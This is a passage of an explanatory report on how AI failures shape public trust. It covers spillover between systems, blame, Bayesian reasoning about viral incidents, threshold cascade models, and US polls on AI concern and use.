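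Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. Across four experiments in different settings, people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. The researchers traced this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. Similarly, in earlier research that Longoni and colleagues cite, people who saw bad advice lost more confidence in an algorithm than in a human adviser, unless the algorithm could learn.

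The two explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose a hospital's AI misses a tumour. If people think all medical AI is alike, they should feel better about a second hospital when they learn it uses a completely different system. If they think AI can't learn, they should feel better when they learn that the first system's makers have corrected the fault. Both beliefs could matter, and the second could strengthen the first, because people who don't expect AI to improve have less reason to expect one system to differ from another.

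People who see AI systems as alike are partly right. Developers often build different products on the same underlying model, and a flaw in that model can appear in all of them. But Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies use systems from many suppliers, and that these systems are unlikely to resemble each other.

Even separately developed models make similar mistakes. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* describes a comparison of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The best models agreed on wrong answers more often than weaker ones did.

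Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes research on how shared failures affect people. For example, if many employers use the same hiring algorithm, an applicant it misjudges could be rejected by all of them. That applicant would have good reason to hold one employer's mistake against the others.

### When a scandal reaches other companies

One company's AI failure can also hurt other companies. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, argue that a crisis spreads to another company only if it both brings that company to mind and looks like a symptom of a wider problem. People are more likely to think of the other company if the two share an industry, country, type of organisation or marketing strategy. A firm that advertises itself as "AI-driven" may therefore be more exposed to a rival's AI scandal than one that uses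 the same software without advertising it.

Their examples include Sports Illustrated, which published AI-generated articles under invented authors' names in 2023. Critics then questioned other publishers that used AI, such as BuzzFeed. In 2024, a charity in Chengdu, China, appealed for donations with AI-generated pictures of people it claimed to help, and journalists began to check other charities' appeals. When the clothing company Levi Strauss announced it would use AI-generated fashion models, the criticism extended to Target, Kohl's and Shein.

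These cases show that criticism can spread between companies, but not how often it does. Wang and Laufer chose them to illustrate spillover, so scandals that affected only one company are missing. It's also hard to tell whether people criticized BuzzFeed because of Sports Illustrated or because they disliked what BuzzFeed was doing.

Wang and Laufer also say that some cities suspended approvals for other robotaxi companies after the 2023 Cruise crash. If the crash also turned San Francisco's voters against other robotaxis, the effect didn't last, since support there later rose well above its earlier level.

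### Less outrage, but also less praise

People can expect more failures from AI without being angrier about them. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human recruiter gave women lower scores. Participants' outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm discriminated and 73 when the human did. They also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically explained the difference in outrage.

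The result from the researchers' first 240 participants was inconclusive, so they recruited more, for a total of about 800. Adding participants after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely. But five more studies, including one with about 1,500 people in the UK, also found less outrage at algorithms.

The company didn't clearly benefit from using an algorithm. In another study, participants rated their outrage at the company before and after they learned of the discrimination. Outrage rose from 24 to 65 when the company used an algorithm, and from 11 to 60 when it used a human recruiter. The increase was smaller with the algorithm, but outrage started higher because some people objected to using an algorithm at all. The final scores weren't significantly different.

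Algorithms also earned less credit for good results. When companies hired unusually few women, participants' negative ratings averaged 54 if an algorithm was responsible and 60 if a human was. When companies hired unusually many women, positive ratings averaged 42 for the algorithm and 51 for the human. Using an algorithm therefore reduced a company's praise for equality more than it reduced its blame for discrimination.

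Bigman also co-authored a paper with nearly the opposite finding about motives, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022). In four studies with 1,252 people, participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. So it is risky to assume that people will always excuse AI because they think it has no motives.

People can be less outraged by an AI's failure than by a person's and still show spillover, expecting other AIs to fail too, because outrage is a judgement about what has already happened. If a lift gets stuck, you probably won't be outraged at it, but you might take the stairs in the next building that has the same kind of lift. Lower outrage could still limit how far the news travels, since people share infuriating stories more. An AI failure might therefore reach fewer people than a similar human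 failure, but change their expectations of other AIs more than the human failure would change their expectations of other people.

### Who gets the blame

People can also shift blame between an AI system and the company behind it. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo gave 180 people scenarios based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Participants divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government, and rated from 1 to 7 how capable the AI was of things such as planning or feeling emotions.

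For each extra point on this scale, people assigned about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3 fewer to the company. The shares had to add up to 100%, and the AI's larger share came mainly from the company rather than the programmers or the government. In later experiments, Joo found that leading people to see more of a mind in an AI, for example by describing it as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog, made them blame it more. The data are from early 2022, before ChatGPT, so people's ideas about AI minds may have changed a lot since.

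Companies may have an incentive to encourage this. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) describe a lawsuit in which families accuse UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, of using an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care to elderly patients. The company says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. Killoran and Park warn that institutions can hide human choices behind the claim that an algorithm decided.

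They still think blaming AI can be useful if investigators treat the blame as a clue. A patient who says "I don't know how it works" may have found that the system lacks transparency, and one who says "I couldn't change what it decided" may have found that it lacks human control.

What gets blamed for a failure could also affect how much people distrust others of the same kind. Longoni and colleagues compared scandals over wrong benefit calculations that involved an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants more strongly expected another algorithm to fail (5.14 on average) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). A company that blames its algorithm might therefore protect its own name while making people more suspicious of other companies' algorithms.

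### Is it a mistake to weigh failures so heavily?

Suppose an AI system fails either once in 100 uses or once in 10,000, and you think the two rates are equally likely. You watch one randomly chosen use, and it fails. That failure is 100 times as likely if the system is the riskier one (1% against 0.01%). The odds were even before and are now 100 to 1, so you should be about 99% sure that the system fails once in 100 uses.

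A success moves the odds much less, because it is almost equally likely either way (99% against 99.99%). The number of successes, n, needed to cancel out one failure is given by:

(0.9999 / 0.99)^n = 100, so n = ln 100 / ln(0.9999 / 0.99) ≈ 463

Someone who gives one failure as much weight as 463 successes is therefore reasoning correctly in this case, without negativity bias. The failure is such strong evidence because failures are rare. If you wanted to know whether an AI could solve one in 100 very hard problems or only one in 10,000, a single success would count as much as 463 failures.

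A viral report is different because the use it describes wasn't chosen at random. Over a million uses, the safer kind of system would still fail about 100 times, and the riskier kind about 10,000 times. Either would give journalists a failure to report, so we learn almost nothing about which kind a system is from hearing that it failed.

The report can still be informative if you know how many failures get attention. Suppose one failure in 1,000 goes viral. Over a million uses, the riskier system would then produce 10 viral stories on average and the safer one 0.1. The table shows what you could conclude from different pieces of information:

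| What you learn | Chance if riskier | Chance if safer | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen use failed | 1% | 0.01% | 100 to 1 towards riskier |
| One randomly chosen use succeeded | 99% | 99.99% | 1.01 to 1 towards safer |
| At least one of a million uses failed | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost none |
| At least one failure went viral | Almost 100% | 9.5% | About 10 to 1 towards riskier |
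| Exactly one failure went viral | 0.045% | 9% | About 200 to 1 towards safer |

The last two rows both involve a viral failure but support opposite conclusions. If you know only that there has been at least one viral story, there may have been many more that you missed, as you would expect from the riskier system. Exactly one viral story in a million uses is reassuring, because the riskier system would probably have produced about ten.

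Most readers can't do this calculation because they don't know how many times people have used a system or what share of its failures goes viral. But they can avoid treating a viral story as if the product had failed the first time they used it themselves. They can also look for figures on failures per use, which are much more informative than any single story.

We can use the same reasoning to work out how much spillover is justified. Suppose the system you watched did fail, and you are now 99% sure that it is the riskier kind. If a second product runs on the same model and has the same failure rate, it is also 99% likely to be the riskier kind. If it doesn't, the first failure is no evidence about it, and the chance stays at 50%. With a 20% chance that the two share a model, the second product has about a 60% chance of being the riskier kind (0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 50%). With an 80% chance,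 the figure is about 89%. Some spillover is therefore reasonable, but it should depend on how similar the systems are.

*How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes experiments in which people assumed that AI finds the same tasks easy and hard as humans do, so they concluded too much from its failures at tasks that humans find easy. If a person couldn't count the letters in a short word, you would doubt their ability to check a contract, but a chatbot that can't count the letters might still be good at checking contracts.

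The same assumption made people too impressed when an AI succeeded at something humans find hard. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a difficult physics problem might trust it to read a simple train timetable, and miss the train because it gave the wrong time.

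## Does opinion about AI move the way a threshold cascade would?

If people hold one AI's failure against other AIs, a run of incidents could start a cascade against AI as a whole. A threshold cascade starts with a small group and then spreads suddenly. It passes between people who know each other, so someone whose friends have given up AI should be more likely to give it up too. In some versions of the model, it is also hard to reverse, because people who have turned against AI keep each other from changing their minds.

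Experiments show that some behaviours spread roughly the way a threshold cascade would. Opinion polls on AI show one large rise in concern, but they can't show whether that concern spread from friend to friend, because pollsters question individuals who don't know one another.

### Do people wait for several contacts?

The sociologist Damon Centola built an online community to test the theory of complex contagion, in which people need reinforcement from several contacts. According to MIT News' *Better health through social networking*, Centola gave 1,528 people anonymous profiles and several "health buddies" each, and emails told them what their buddies were doing. In some networks, a person's buddies tended to be each other's buddies too, while in others most links ran between people with no buddies in common. Centola then recorded who signed up for a forum that rated health resources.

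In the clustered networks, 54% of people signed up, compared with 38% in the others, and sign-ups spread four times as fast. These results fit Centola and Macy's earlier simulations, in which too many random links stopped a behaviour from spreading.

According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Spreading Behavior Online*, Centola assigned people to networks at random, started the spread in each of 12 networks with one person, and got the same result in every trial. So differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the gap.

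The experiment also found that people who joined the forum were more likely to come back if they had more buddies in it, but this is weak evidence for a threshold because a simple contagion would produce almost the same pattern. Among people who joined, 15% of those with one buddy in the forum came back, compared with more than 30% of those with two and more than 40% of those with three. If each buddy independently gave a person a 15% chance of returning, two would give 28% (1 − 0.85²) and three would give 39%.

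In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017), Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues tested whether posts also spread this way. They created 39 Twitter bots, which attracted about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed more than one bot. The bots then promoted eight new hashtags, including one that encouraged flu vaccination and one for pictures of a celebrity's face on a turkey.

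The researchers compared two explanations of who retweeted. In the simple one, every tweet a person sees has the same chance of prompting a retweet. If q is the chance of seeing a tweet, ρ the chance that a tweet they see prompts a retweet, and N the number of tweets sent to them, then:

chance of a retweet = 1 − (1 − ρq)^N

In the simple explanation, five tweets from one account have the same effect as one tweet from each of five accounts. In the complex explanation, only the number of different accounts matters, and the chance of a retweet rises steeply near a threshold. The complex explanation fitted the data better at every value of q the researchers tried.

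However, users chose how many of the accounts to follow. People who follow six strangers may also retweet strangers readily, and that would look like a response to reinforcement. If the result does hold for bad news, even sharing an incident report may depend on how many contacts have shared it, and the contrast between news that spreads easily and behaviour that doesn't is less sharp than in the models.

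### A minority of one quarter

Committed minorities can also overturn an established habit. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired members at random and asked both to name a face in a picture. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in people who worked for them and always used a different name.

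In five groups, this minority made up less than 25% of members, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the other five, it made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other members switched. In one comparison, a single extra person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

The researchers explain this with a model in which people use whichever name most of their recent partners used. Let c be the committed minority's share of the group, and x the share of the other members who use the new name. The chance that a random partner uses it is:

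p = c + (1 − c)x

Suppose people remember their last 12 partners, which is within the range that fitted the data. They use the new name if at least seven of the 12 did, and choose at random if exactly six did. The group settles where the chance of using the new name equals x, much as Granovetter's crowd settles where F(r) equals r. For a very large group that starts with the old name, this gives:

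| Committed minority | Other members who end up using the new name |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3% |
| 21% | 2% |
| 24% | About 8% |
| 25% | Nearly 100% |

Centola and colleagues put the tipping point for large groups at 24.3%. At 24%, people return to the old name as fast as others adopt the new one, but at 25%, adoption is faster and each new convert makes the next conversion more likely.

They also stress that a quarter isn't a universal figure. It takes a larger minority to sway people with longer memories. More importantly, the players' only reason to prefer one name was that other people used it. People have many other reasons to like or dislike AI, and they aren't paid to agree with strangers about it.

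Applying the figure directly to AI gives a wrong prediction. In 2025, 27% of Americans said they would not let AI help with their daily activities at all (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). That is more than a quarter, yet chatbot use kept rising. Those 27% weren't a committed minority in the experiment's sense, because most of them probably weren't trying to convert anyone.

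All three experiments also measured how people adopt a behaviour. None tested whether people abandon a useful tool after bad news, as they would have to in a cascade against AI. Joining a health forum or retweeting a joke takes little effort, and Centola told MIT News that people would probably be slower to adopt behaviour that required more of them.

### One jump and three flat years

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has regularly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the results:

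| Year | More concerned | More excited | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the first week of August 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). The rise followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Pew doesn't link the rise to any AI incident. People in the industry also issued public warnings during those months, including an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

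With no survey in between, this series can't show whether concern jumped within a fortnight or rose steadily over eight months. The meaning of "AI" may have changed too. An analyst quoted by TechNewsWorld said people who answered in 2021 had very different technologies in mind. Pew's 2021 question also referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition, so that year's figure is the least comparable.

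More people had heard about AI by August 2023, but that can't explain the rise in concern by itself. Concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were less concerned both times, so wider awareness would probably have lowered overall concern slightly if views within each group had stayed the same.

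Kennedy and colleagues report that between 2023 and 2025, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% to 47%, while concern fell by two points. If every extra AI story had added to public alarm, concern should have risen.

The overall figures combine different trends by age. Concern rose mainly between 2021 and 2023 among people aged 30 and over, but Park notes that it is still rising among younger adults. A steady rise over five years doesn't look much like a cascade, although a slow cascade could produce one.

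The three flat years don't show whether there was a cascade either. A cascade levels off once it has reached everyone whose threshold it can meet, but an ordinary reaction to a new technology also levels off. The flat years don't demonstrate hysteresis, because researchers would need to see whether concern stayed high after its cause had gone, and chatbots are still in use.

Other polls suggest that opinion has become more negative recently. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' views of AI soured as their use of it increased. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents to that poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the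 share who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

These results are compatible with Pew's flat trend. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can become much more concerned, or angry, without changing their answer to Pew's question.

### What the polls found in late 2026

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026, all of which used random sampling rather than volunteers. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. The gap varied a lot, partly because some pollsters offered a middle answer. In Pew's survey, which offered one, 37% of people chose the middle answer, 52% were negative and 9% were positive.

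The autumn polls covered different topics again. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) describes a survey by ABC, The Washington Post and the research company Ipsos about AI's effect on society and on people personally.

| Question | Date in 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer |
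|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? (Pew) | June | 52% | 9% |
| Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac) | March | 55% | 34% |
| Is AI bad or good for society? (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | October | 57% | 42% |
| Is AI bad or good for you personally? (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | October | 49% | 50% |

In the AP-NORC survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about what it could do for science even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

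Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In the ABC survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. If a small group were to start a cascade, those 17% would be the obvious candidates, but the poll didn't measure how many of them act on that view or whether their friends would notice.

Threshold models describe what people do after they see others act, but people answer pollsters in private. Concern about AI could be at 52% nationally while most people believed it was much rarer, or much more common, among their friends. Those beliefs would matter more to a cascade than the national figure.

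### People who use AI and distrust it

While opinion was souring, more people were using AI. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) found that about half of adults used chatbots, compared with about a third in 2024, although Pew changed the question in between. In February 2026, 51% didn't use chatbots and 24% used them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that use of ChatGPT alone rose from 34% of adults to 44% in a year.

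Even a single poll can show use of AI and worry about it rising together. In late 2025, Fox News found that 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, up 6 points since June, and 63% were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years.

Many people must be both willing to use AI and concerned about it. In Kennedy and colleagues' 2025 survey, 73% of adults would let AI help them at least a little with daily activities, and 50% were more concerned than excited about it. Those figures add up to 123%, so at least 23% of adults were in both groups. In the Rutgers survey, worry was almost as common among people who used AI daily (48%) as among all adults (50%).

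Granovetter's model has no place for people who use AI regularly and are also frightened by it, because everyone in the model has either joined or not. If joining means giving up AI, the cascade is going backwards, because more people use AI every year. If it means becoming concerned, the cascade reached half the country by 2023 and then stopped.

A threshold model that treats using AI and speaking against it as separate choices could describe someone who does both. Suppose a lawyer starts using a chatbot once a third of her colleagues do, because otherwise she would fall behind, and starts to speak against AI once half of her friends have. Both thresholds can be met in the same month. The two choices could even reinforce each other, if seeing how much work her colleagues hand over to AI makes her worry about her job.

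People also have a reason to use something they wish were less common. A student might wish that nobody wrote essays with AI but still use it because everyone else on the course does. In the ABC survey, more people thought AI was bad for society than thought it was bad for them.

In such a case, behaviour could stay the same long after opinion had changed. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* tests a threshold model with this feature in a large laboratory experiment. Participants' preferences changed gradually while pressure to conform held their behaviour in place. According to the theory, behaviour should tip only once that pressure is too weak to hold it. If AI use worked this way, opinion could sour for years while use kept growing, until people suddenly retreated from it. But polls would look the same during those years if no retreat were coming.

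Acceptance also depends on the task, so the same patient could easily accept AI translation but refuse an AI diagnosis. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that people were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides insurance claims. Most wanted a human to review the AI's work. For tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable.

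People may also forgo AI because it doesn't interest them, rather than in protest. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use chatbots why not, six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, making it the most common one. Privacy and accuracy came next. Someone who has never wanted a chatbot hasn't retreated from AI, so researchers who counted all non-users as opponents would greatly overestimate the opposition.

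### The data centre down the road

Opposition to data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, is separate from both use of AI and concern about it. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC survey opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own communities.

Much of this seems to be about electricity. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, only 12% of people supported a data centre if it would raise energy bills by $50 a month. When asked for their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Someone can trust a chatbot and use it every day but still oppose a data centre that would raise their bills.

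A threshold model may fit a campaign against a data centre better than it fits national opinion about AI. Neighbours can see who has signed a petition or come to a meeting, and speaking out is easier when many others have come. Many of them know each other, so they can hear the same view from several people they know, which is the reinforcement a complex contagion needs. A council's decision also applies to everyone, so a successful campaign can stop a project even if nobody stops using AI.

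It is less clear whether such campaigns would add up to a national movement. In Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?*, the political scientist Andy Hall notes that AI ranked 29th among issues important to Americans, and that people have viewed social media negatively for ten years without much political action. He predicts a real backlash only if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI.

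### Other reasons for opinion to move together

The simplest way to explain the polls without peer influence is that everybody sees the same news. When ChatGPT appeared, millions of people heard about it within weeks, and many could have become concerned independently, like people on a street opening umbrellas when it rains. The timing of news can also make groups become concerned in the same order as they would in a cascade. If technology workers hear about an incident on Monday and their friends in other jobs hear about it on Thursday, concern will seem to pass from one group to the other even if nobody discusses it.

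Friends also tend to be alike, which makes it hard to detect influence between them, as Mønsted and colleagues point out. Suppose a town has two equally large groups who never mix, and nobody in either group influences anyone else's opinion of AI. In one group, 60% of people worry about AI, and in the other, 20% do. If you pick a person and one of their friends at random, the person is worried 50% of the time when the friend is worried and 33% of the time when the friend isn't. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this that worried friends make people worry.

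Expected job losses are another possible cause. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%, which might help to explain why their concern is still climbing. But YouGov (2026) found no significant change in views on AI and jobs between September 2025 and February 2026. The rise Gallup found could have happened before or after those months, or the results could differ because the polls used different samples and questions.

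Personal experience with AI probably affects opinion too, but it's unclear in which direction. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study of 37 countries in which people who used AI more tended to trust it more and feel better about it. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more, and Gallup can't tell which. The United States was one of only three countries in the study where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones. Use doesn't guarantee a good opinion, since young American adults use chatbots the most but are more likely than older Americans to expect AI to harm society.

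Politicians may lead opinion as well. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, with a Republican in the White House, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. These changes partly offset each other, so the national figure rose only from 62% to 67%, a smaller change than in either party.

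People trust the government less when the other party runs it, so this reversal needn't mean they changed their minds about AI. Answers to other questions suggest that some people did. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans distrusted AI companies; two years earlier, the parties had not differed meaningfully. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

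Many people's friends share their politics, so separate cascades among Democrats and Republicans might move the two parties' opinions in different directions, which a single cascade through the whole public wouldn't do. But the polls would look the same whether Democrats picked up their distrust of AI companies from politicians, from friends, or from friends who had listened to politicians.

### How to detect peer influence

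The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans the same questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and broke down the answers by party, age and AI use. If one group's opinion changed months before another's, that would be consistent with the first group influencing the second. But group averages can't show whether any individual's opinion changed after their friends' did.

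Surveys that question each person only once are even less help. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in data from 2023 that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning it. That could help predict support for regulation, but it can't show where people's sense of risk came from.

To test for a threshold cascade, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, record who their friends are, and note when each person heard about an AI incident, changed their opinion of AI, and changed how they use it. They could then compare people who heard the same news on the same day but whose friends reacted differently. Even then, friends might react alike because they were already similar rather than because they influenced each other.

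An experiment could avoid this. A large company could pay some randomly chosen employees to stop using its chatbot for a month and tell their colleagues they have stopped. Researchers would then compare how many of the other employees stop too, depending on how many of their close colleagues were chosen. Because the choice is random, employees with two chosen colleagues should on average resemble those with none, and see the same news.

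With invented numbers, the explanations would predict roughly these increases in the share of unpaid employees who stop, compared with employees who have no paid colleagues:

| Explanation | One paid colleague | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared news or similar friends, no influence | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Simple contagion, 4% chance per colleague | 4 points | 8 points | 12 points |
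| Complex contagion, a tenth of employees with a threshold of two | 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |

A colleague who stops for money sets a weaker example than one who stops because the chatbot invented a court case, so the experiment might underestimate real influence. Social media companies could run a more realistic experiment. *Complex contagions* describes an experiment in which researchers reduced the positive posts that some Facebook users saw and the negative posts that others saw, which changed the emotional tone of what those users wrote. A platform could similarly show accurate incident reports to randomly chosen users, then survey their friends who hadn't seen the reports. If those friends became warier of AI or used it less, the change must have come through the people they knew.

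## What do the models imply for deploying AI and reporting its failures?

No experiment has yet shown people giving up AI because those around them did, so any advice drawn from threshold models depends on whether people influence each other in this way. If they do, it matters when companies release AI products, whom they release them to and how they report failures. Much of that advice fails if people mostly react to the news on their own.

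### From 4% to nearly everyone

Granovetter's rule can also describe refusal, if r is the share of people who refuse to use AI and F(r) is the share whose threshold is at or below r:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and people go back to using AI if refusal drops below their threshold. All the numbers in this example are invented.

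If the average threshold is 30%, about 2% of people refuse whatever anyone else does. Their example brings in a few more, and refusal settles near 4%. Now suppose a run of incidents makes everyone readier to refuse, so that the average falls to 25%:

| Step | Refusing, average threshold 30% | Refusing, average threshold 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 3% | 9% |
| 3 | 4% | 14% |
| 4 | 4% | 23% |
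| 5 | 4% | 46% |
| 6 | 4% | 92% |
| 7 | 4% | Nearly 100% |

An even smaller fall would have been enough, because refusal can't settle at a low level once the average is below about 29.1%. Just below that point, refusal would rise slowly for dozens of steps before it accelerated, so a company watching the early figures would see little to worry about.

Suppose the companies then fix the faults, and the average threshold returns to 30%. Nobody comes back, because almost everyone still sees far more people refusing than their threshold requires. The table follows the same population as its average threshold changes:

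| Average threshold | Share who refuse |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4% |
| 25% | Nearly 100% |
| 30% again | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% | 96% |
| 75% | Almost nobody |

Acceptance returns only when the average passes about 71%. Reversing the effect of a 5-point fall therefore takes a rise of about 46 points. This hysteresis appears even though this model, unlike the asymmetric ones, gives negative messages no extra weight.

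The result depends on people watching each other closely. If they noticed only half of all refusals, an average threshold of 25% would produce 8% refusal instead of nearly 100%. Even if everyone had already refused, returning the average threshold to 30% would reduce refusal to about 3%.

Mass media could change the outcome in either direction. Suppose people base half of their estimate of how many others refuse on the people they know and half on the news, and the news makes it seem that 30% refuse when only 4% do. With an average threshold of 30%, about 99% of people would end up refusing. If the news then stopped showing refusals, nearly all of them would stop refusing.

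Nothing like this mass refusal has happened in the United States, where use of AI has grown while concern has stayed high. But if the first version of the model were right, a company would do better to spend money preventing a small loss of confidence than to rely on winning people back later.

### Two incidents close together

With an average threshold of 30%, refusal has a tipping point at about 13%. Below that level it falls back to 4%, and above it nearly everyone ends up refusing. If an incident makes an extra 6% of people refuse at once, refusal rises from 4% to 10%, then falls to about 8% after three steps and 7% after four.

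A second incident of the same size pushes refusal past the tipping point if it happens within three steps of the first, but refusal recovers from both if the gap is four steps or more.

A company can't use the model to decide how far apart to release risky products or how long to postpone a launch after a failure, because nobody knows whether a step corresponds to a day or a year. It also can't control the gap between incidents on its own if spillover makes people count its competitors' incidents too.

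The advice on timing fails if people hear about incidents mainly from mass media. A report on national television might make 10% of people refuse AI on the same evening, which would pass the tipping point without a second incident. If people respond only to the news and never to each other, there is no tipping point, and two incidents would do about the same damage a week apart as a year apart.

### Close communities

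Centola and Macy's work suggests that refusal would spread most easily where people have many contacts in common. Harris and Topaz found that when two groups differ in how easily they tip, mixing them can keep the more easily tipped group stable, but only until people's influence within their own group passes a sharp limit. They modelled harmful conduct inside institutions, but something similar happens in the refusal example.

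Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups with average thresholds of 25% and 45%. The result depends on how much of their attention people give to their own group:

| Attention to own group | Refusing in the first group | Refusing in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | Under 1% |
| 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 1% |

When people pay equal attention to both groups, the calm second group holds back the wary first one. When people give 65% of their attention to their own group, members of the first group see enough of each other's refusals for almost all of them to refuse, and the second group still sees enough of those refusals to tip as well. At 90%, the first group still tips, but the second sees too little of its refusals to follow.

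A company that introduces AI to a close-knit profession or a small town might therefore see either very little refusal or a great deal, and a national average could hide both outcomes. The greatest danger to general acceptance comes from a community that is close to tipping into widespread refusal and connected enough to influence others, rather than from the most isolated community.

These differences shrink if both groups get their impression of other people from the same television channel or news app. Each group would then see about the same level of refusal, and who knew whom would matter much less.

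### The first users

In the population with an average threshold of 25%, the cascade starts with the 5% of people who refuse even if nobody else does. If a company left them out of a trial, refusal among the rest would start at zero and stay there unless something pushed it above about 7%.

Keeping sceptics out of trials would still be a poor strategy. Some may refuse because the tool works badly for them, and those people are the most likely to tell the company about the tool's faults. The company would also still face the sceptics when it released the tool to everyone. It would do better to find out why they refuse and fix what they object to before then.

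Early users may also be unusually hard to put off. Programmers, for example, started discussing ChatGPT earlier than writers did and were more positive about it. If a trial's volunteers had an average threshold of 60%, almost none would refuse, but the same tool could fail completely among people with an average of 25%. So a trial without complaints is weak evidence of how the public will react, unless the volunteers resemble the public.

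Choosing the first users carefully helps even less if the media report on the trial. People who have never used the tool can read about its failures and decide not to try it.

### Trust and retelling

If reports of failures can start a cascade, companies might seem to have a reason to publish fewer of them. Older research on risk contains arguments for and against that conclusion.

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to lose than to win, partly because accidents are visible while good management often means that nothing happens. People also give more weight to bad events than to good ones, and find sources of bad news more credible. Once people distrust an organisation, they tend to avoid the contact with it that might change their minds.

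Slovic described a study in which 103 students rated how 45 news events would affect their trust in the managers of a local nuclear power plant. The bad events generally reduced trust more than the good ones increased it. But the events were invented, and a larger reaction to bad events can be reasonable when failures are rare.

The only good event that strongly increased trust was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. If people feel the same way about AI, a company might gain more trust by letting an independent body stop a deployment than by publishing good news about its safety record.

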